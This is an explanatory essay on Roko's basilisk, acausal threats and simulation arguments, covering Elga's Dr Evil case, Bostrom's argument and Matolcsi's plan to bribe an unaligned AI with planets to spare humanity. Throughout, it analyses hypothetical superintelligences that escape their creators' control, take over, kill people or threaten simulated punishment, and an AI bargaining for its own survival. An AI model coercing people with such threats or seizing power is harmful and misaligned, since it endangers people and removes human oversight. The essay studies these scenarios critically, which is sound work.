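Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked why we should expect norms at all, since civilisations might instead merge their goals into one. He also thought that many of the participants could be AIs that had escaped their creators' control, which would make the result even harder to predict. Critch replied that merging goals already requires norms about boundaries. The parties have to agree on how much weight each goal gets, and on what to do about someone who exaggerates her preferences to get a larger share. This reply answers Dai's first question well, but it gives much less reason to think that the resulting norms would protect people who have nothing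 to offer.

Critch doesn't claim that these norms would protect us from AI. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, and notes that people often treat one another badly despite having norms of their own. His argument makes the basilisk less likely because it gives a powerful AI a reason not to treat people badly, but that reason may not be strong enough to stop it.

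### Could it work on some people?

Most people who have studied the basilisk think that acausal threats don't work on humans. A small minority disagrees, arguing roughly that the woman only needs to understand the short piece of reasoning that leads a superintelligence to punish people, which is simple enough for a human to follow, rather than its whole mind. They also argue that the basilisk can influence behaviour, since it frightens some people. Critch's norms, they say, may cover only beings able to take part in such bargains, much as people leave animals out of theirs. Finally, they note that critics of the basilisk disagree about why it fails, so perhaps none of their objections is decisive.

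A few people who hold this view add that someone who has thought about the basilisk long enough can no longer escape the threat by deciding to ignore it. They conclude that she should give in.

The point about animals is a fair criticism of Critch, but the rest of the case is weak. The woman can follow a short argument and learn what an AI might consider, but not what it will conclude, because an AI that decides to punish and one that decides not to could both go through the same few steps. People's fear gives the AI a reason to punish only if they would have been less afraid of an AI that was never going to punish anyone, as the analysis of its motives showed.

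Under functional decision theory, a person can still refuse the threat without having vowed to do so before she thought of it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the theory's followers need no binding commitments because they can adopt the best policy on the spot. If a woman worries for a year and refuses today, an AI that predicts her well would have predicted her refusal.

Disagreement about why the basilisk fails is also not evidence that it works. Suppose four objections each have a 70% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The real objections overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but several objections still make the basilisk less likely than one alone would. Those who favor giving in can reply that even 0.8% is too high when the punishment is terrible enough. They are then defending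 the wager, and they need to explain why giving in would reduce the agent's risk at all.

Giving in may increase the danger. If a person gives in to one acausal threatener, all the others have a reason to threaten her too, and their demands may conflict. With the numbers used earlier, someone who gives in to 11 threateners loses 1,100 units, more than the 1,000 she would lose if one of them punished her. Superintelligences might agree among themselves not to compete for the same victims, but she could not know whether they had.

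### What has a proof behind it

The threshold of 1 in 11 follows from simple arithmetic if the threatener responds to the target's policy. It is much harder to say whether a rational threatener would do so. The theorems that Critch cites are about reaching agreement and don't show that anyone can resist a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival, but they haven't proved that none exists. When a reader asked Samin whether a formal version of such a theory would produce the outcomes he describes, another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

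The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but he still thought the proposal could stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster if the commitments already overlapped a little.

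In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will settle the matter less destructively than by carrying out their threats. Such an agreement could limit the damage even if nobody proves that rational agents don't make threats.

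## Could you already be in the AI's simulation?

A policy of refusing threats protects the woman only while she is out of the AI's reach. According to the simulation argument, she may already be inside its computer. Suppose the AI runs many copies of her up to the moment she decides whether to help, and gives each copy exactly her memories and experiences. She can't tell by introspection whether she is the original. If she is a copy and refuses, the AI can punish her directly.

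The possibility of being a simulated copy can persuade even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) to help the AI, because a copy's refusal is an ordinary cause of her punishment. Only her self-locating belief has changed, in that she is no longer certain that she lives before the AI exists.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message, and he knows its messages are always true. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is now reading the same message and having the same experiences. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise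 it will torture him.

Dr Evil might answer that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But the duplicate is thinking the same thing, and he also remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and should therefore surrender. (Elga assumes that Dr Evil's plans are not worth the risk of torture to him.)

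The general principle is that someone who is sure that several people in her world are having exactly her experiences should give equal credence to being each of them. With 999 copies and one original, she should be 99.9% confident that she is a copy.

The principle applies only to people in the same possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to *every* situation that would feel the same from the inside. A person shouldn't be 50% confident that she is a lone brain in a vat merely because she couldn't tell the difference. Whether the world contains such a brain, or whether an AI ever makes copies of the woman, is a separate question. Dr Evil has a trustworthy message about his duplicate, but the woman has received no such message about copies of her.

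### What 999 copies are worth

Let s be her credence that an AI will run 999 copies of her and punish those that refuse to help it. Her credence that she is one of the copies is then s × 0.999. Suppose again that she would lose 100 units of whatever she values by helping and 1,000,000 by being punished.

| Chance that the AI makes the copies (s) | Her credence in being a copy | Expected harm from refusing |
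|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 1% | 0.999% | 9,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00999% | 99.9 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | about 1 |

She should help only if s is above about 1 in 10,000. Extra copies make almost no difference, because her credence in being a copy cannot exceed s. A million copies would raise it only from 99.9% to 99.9999% of s. The 99.9% figure therefore has little effect on her decision, which depends on a small chance of a terrible punishment, as in the wager.

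This calculation treats her own situation as no evidence about whether the copies exist. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* treats it as strong evidence. The post compares the world as it appears with a universe full of simulated observers who are wondering whether to help. In the first, perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question, while in the second nearly everybody does. If she reasons as though she were a random pick from all observers, finding herself considering the question should multiply the odds of the second world by 10,000. (Bostrom calls this way of reasoning the self-sampling assumption.)

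That is a large adjustment, but whether she should help still depends on her initial estimate. If she first put the chance of such a universe at 1 in a billion, she should now put it at about 1 in 100,000. Refusing then has an expected harm of about 10 units, so she should still refuse. If she started at 1 in 10 million, she would reach about 1 in 1,000 and should help.

The adjustment also raises the odds of *any* universe full of people thinking about the basilisk, including one whose simulators punish helpers and one whose simulators leave everybody alone. So it gives her no reason to think simulators who punish refusal are more common than the others. The post's author concedes that the reasoning would apply to any such universe. In the comments he also wonders whether it works at all, since exactly one observer is her on either hypothesis. Philosophers still disagree about how to count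 in such cases.

### Is equal credence right?

Elga defends his principle with a sleeper called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. On waking, he doesn't know which of the two people he is. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads:

- It should be 10%.
- It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had no effect on the duplication.
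- It should stay at 10% if he learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

These claims imply equal credence. The second implies that "heads and Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails and Al", and the third implies that it is also a ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities must therefore be equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each heads possibility.

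The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position the third claim describes. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody with Al's memories was going to wake up either way.

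Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this step is circular, because it is justified only for someone who already accepts equal credence. Suppose Al trusts his memories enough to be 90% confident that he is Al. He then gives 9% to "heads and Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and 9% to "tails and duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1). If he learns that one of these two is true, his credence in heads should be 50%. Elga's figure of 10% is correct only if Al started with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate.

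Elga can still reply that the alternative is odd, because Al would know before going to sleep that whoever woke up would be 50% confident of heads, even though the coin lands heads only one time in ten. This makes equal credence attractive but doesn't prove that it is correct.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects more broadly that principles of this kind usually confuse risk, where someone knows the odds, with uncertainty, where they don't. He also argues that such principles tend to lead to incoherent views in paradoxical cases. If he is right, having no idea which of two people you are is not a reason to assign each possibility a probability of exactly one half.

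These objections to the principle are serious, but they do little to weaken the basilisk argument. If the woman knew that the copies existed, helping would be worthwhile as long as she thought there was at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that she was one of them. Few people who doubt the exact figure of 99.9% would put the chance that low.

### What the AI would have to copy

The argument requires that a simulated person can be conscious. If simulations have no experiences, the woman can tell she isn't one because she has experiences. Many philosophers think the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness. Others, such as John Searle, reply that simulating a mind doesn't make it conscious, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anybody wet. The dispute is unresolved, but uncertainty about it doesn't remove much of the risk by itself. If the woman is 50% confident that simulations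 can be conscious, she should only halve her credence in being a copy.

The AI would also need enough information about her. It might have her messages, her photographs and perhaps her DNA, but these don't record everything she was thinking when she decided not to help. If 100 independent yes-or-no facts about her mind left no trace, there would be about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and any one guess would almost certainly produce somebody else. The AI could do better if she were still alive when it arrived, or if her brain had survived intact, but it would still have to work backwards to her state on the day she chose.

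A defender of the argument can reply that the copies needn't be accurate. A simulated woman with invented memories would believe they were real, so a woman can't rule out being simulated by arguing that nobody could have reconstructed her. This is true, but Elga's principle no longer applies, because the invented woman's experiences differ from those of any original. The AI also wouldn't be carrying out the threat Roko described, because it would be torturing someone who matches nobody who refused to help it.

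People often object that harm to a copy isn't harm to them. This is a good objection to a slightly different threat, in which the AI recreates people after their deaths and tortures the recreations, without making them repeat the decision. The woman knows she isn't such a recreation, because nobody is torturing her. She has a selfish reason to worry only if the recreation would be her. Some philosophers think a person survives wherever her memories and character continue, and others think she ends with her body. The first view becomes awkward if the AI makes 999 recreations, because 999 different people could not all be her.

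The simulation argument doesn't require her to decide whether a copy of her would be the same person. If she is the copy, she will feel the pain whatever her relation to the original.

### Why would the AI run the copies?

The Philosophy Defense Force has an ordinary reason to make its duplicate, because the real Dr Evil is still deciding and may surrender. The confined AI in Armstrong's story has the same reason, because its jailer can still decide to release it. But by the time Roko's AI runs its copies, the original woman has already helped or refused, and a copy who helps only gives simulated money to a simulated charity.

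An AI that follows CDT therefore has no reason to run the copies, unless it values punishment for its own sake. The simulation argument can frighten a target who follows CDT, but it normally requires the AI to follow a different decision theory. The earlier objections to acausal threats then apply to the AI's decision to make the copies, and they lower s.

An AI might simulate the past for other reasons, such as historical research. In that case, it would have no particular reason to punish anyone in the simulation for refusing to help.

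A discussion under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that the AI might also punish people because it suspects that it is itself in a simulation, whose makers will punish it if it doesn't. A commenter replied that every simulator in a very long chain could have the same fear, and that it could turn out to be unfounded at the end. The fear could also make the AI merciful, if it suspected that its makers disliked cruelty.

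Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion, because Dr Evil could protect himself. Before the message arrived, he could install hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each with his experiences, and arrange for each to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think that he was probably one of those brains, so he would not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". The woman faces the same difficulty if one AI might run copies of her that it punishes for refusing and another might run even more that it punishes for helping.

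### Bostrom's simulation argument

Popular accounts often support the basilisk with the simulation argument that Bostrom published in 2003. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to simulate their ancestors, and let N be the average number of complete histories that each of them simulates. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f × N / (f × N + 1)

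If f is 1% and N is 1,000, this is about 91%. If f is one in a million and N stays the same, it is about 0.1%. Bostrom concluded, without claiming to know which, that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches the stage where it could run many such simulations, almost no civilisation that reaches that stage chooses to run them, or almost everyone like us is simulated.

Even if someone is certain that she is simulated, this argument gives her no reason to think that more simulators punish people for refusing to help an AI than for helping. Only that difference could make helping worthwhile.

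### Paying an AI to spare people

Similar reasoning might persuade an AI to treat people well. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans build a safe superintelligence, they should later simulate societies on the verge of building AI and watch what happens when an AI takes over. To earn a reward, the simulated AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It also has to alter its own code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The humans then give it ten planets in the real universe, whereas an AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

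An AI that had just taken over the real world wouldn't know whether it was in one of these tests. Suppose it wants to turn as many planets as possible into paperclips, and that by sparing people it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a test. If s is now the AI's credence that it is in a test, it should spare people when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%). Above that threshold, it would spare people even if its world were real.

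The number of simulations matters only for some AIs. To persuade an AI that follows CDT, the humans would want to run enough simulations that most AIs in this position are in one. An AI that chooses whole policies, and cares about paperclips wherever they are, would instead compare total gains with total losses. Let p be the fraction of worlds in which humans succeed, and R the number of planets they give the AI in each of those worlds. For this AI, sparing people is worthwhile if p × R > 1 − p. If p is 10%, the humans must give it more than 9 planets.

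Such an AI wouldn't care whether the humans ran a million simulations and gave it ten planets in each, or ran one and gave it ten million. Matolcsi accepted this when commenters raised it, but he would still run the million simulations because the first AI to take over might reason according to causal decision theory (CDT).

The AI may have to give up far more than one planet to spare humanity, because keeping Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and he thinks the survivors could offer it several times that in return. He doesn't present the plan as a reliable defence, since an AI in a hurry to seize power might kill a great many people first, and some AIs might not take simulation arguments seriously.

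### Who would pay?

Nate Soares had already criticised weaker versions of this idea, and he argued with Matolcsi at length in the comments. He mainly doubted that the survivors would have enough resources. Only humans in worlds where things went well can provide them, and those worlds may be far outnumbered by worlds where things went badly.

Soares pointed out that being 20% confident of success is different from expecting success in 20% of the branches of reality. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails may be 50% confident of heads, but every toss will land the same way. Our failure might be similarly settled. If success would have taken 75 lucky quantum events in a row, each with even odds, only one world would survive for about every 4 × 10²² that failed. The survivors could then trade away all their matter and still struggle to get a single star for the failed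 worlds.

Including worlds that split off from ours longer ago adds more survivors, but they would have less connection to us and many more doomed populations to rescue. Matolcsi argued that our own willingness to give up resources for such a rescue would partly save us, because it is linked to theirs. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong.

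Matolcsi replied that the survivors only need to come from a similar civilisation that was also unsure beforehand whether it would succeed, since both would then have had the same reason to insure each other. They don't have to be our near-twins. He also thought that chance plays a larger part than Soares allowed. A quantum fluctuation could have decided whether Soares was ever born. If fifty years of such events could change the odds of success by no more than 1 in 2⁷⁵, Soares's life's work couldn't change them by more than that either, and he might do more good by buying bednets.

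Soares agreed that going back fifty years would make a big difference. He said he meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, not as an estimate of our chances. That makes his objection much less decisive, because the offer could still work if success is merely unlikely. If p is one in a million, the survivors have to give up about a million planets, a tiny part of what they would own.

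A commenter suggested that an AI that had wiped out humanity could run competing simulations to reassure young AIs that they were safe to do the same, which is a version of Elga's brain race. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that the contest would depend on who was willing to give up more. An AI that only wants planets would not give up more than one planet to gain another, whereas some humans would willingly give up ten to save Earth.

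### Could they pick us out?

Soares also doubted that distant humans could direct their payments at the right AI. They would have to distinguish the civilisations that existed and died from those that only could have existed. He compared this to a gas that has spread out from the corner of a box. Anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but it is extremely hard to find one that would trace back to the corner. If 50 yes-or-no questions about the dead civilisation remain open, the distant humans have about 10¹⁵ candidates to choose from, nearly all of them imaginary.

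However, the AI also cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose there are only two AIs, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews, and neither knows which it is. Each would lose one planet by sparing people if it is real and gain ten if it is simulated. At even odds, each expects to gain 4.5 planets, so both spare people. The real AI does so even though nobody has simulated it or knows that it wants paperclips.

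Soares eventually accepted a reply of this kind. He had been privately negotiating a bet on the question with Matolcsi, and then wrote publicly that this part of his argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect". Another commenter was not persuaded, because an ideal reasoner might be able to tell a real world from the simulators' guesses. He conceded that a reasoner with limited powers might not be able to. That concession seems right, since a young AI would have limited powers.

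Soares still expects any actual trade to be less comforting. An AI might store records of the people it killed and sell them to aliens it met later, who could want them for strange reasons. He thinks it is fair to describe that outcome as the AI killing everyone.

### Accepting the offer while rejecting the threat

Someone who rejects the basilisk because she thinks people shouldn't give in to threats can consistently say that an AI should accept Matolcsi's offer of planets, provided that refusing would leave the AI no worse off than if nobody had simulated it. To try to guarantee this, Matolcsi wants every simulated AI, including those that fail, to be satisfied that it exists.

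The distinction is less clear in the terms he suggests for an AI that wants only to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to an AI on humanity's side, have a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and have at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. Even a 25% chance may be better than never existing, but it could be worse than what an indifferent simulator would allow. Soares thinks a sensible AI that cared about its own simulated experiences would treat such terms as a threat and ignore them.

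If she instead rejects the basilisk because the AI gains nothing by punishing people after the fact, she should have a similar doubt about the humans. By the time they can hand planets to a simulated AI, they have already survived, and doing so won't save anyone in a world where things went badly. Matolcsi worries that his future self, a million years after the danger, won't want to give up the planets, so he wanted to commit himself now. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend his adult fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. He later limited his pledge to the case where no serious new objection turns up.

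The humans may still be more likely to give the reward than the AI is to carry out the punishment. They might do so out of loyalty to people whose fate they nearly shared, or because they had promised. An AI could also read what they wrote beforehand, which was Matolcsi's main reason for publishing the proposal. Doubts about simulated consciousness don't weaken the offer in the same way, because an AI that wants paperclips can be uncertain whether its world is real without being conscious.

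Anyone who finds the offer convincing should also consider whether she is living in one of these simulations. Matolcsi thinks there is a good chance that she is. The humans running the simulation would be testing the AI, and they might want nothing from the people inside. He would prefer those people to be actors from outside or not to be conscious. If that were impossible, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed, whether or not they had helped build the AI.
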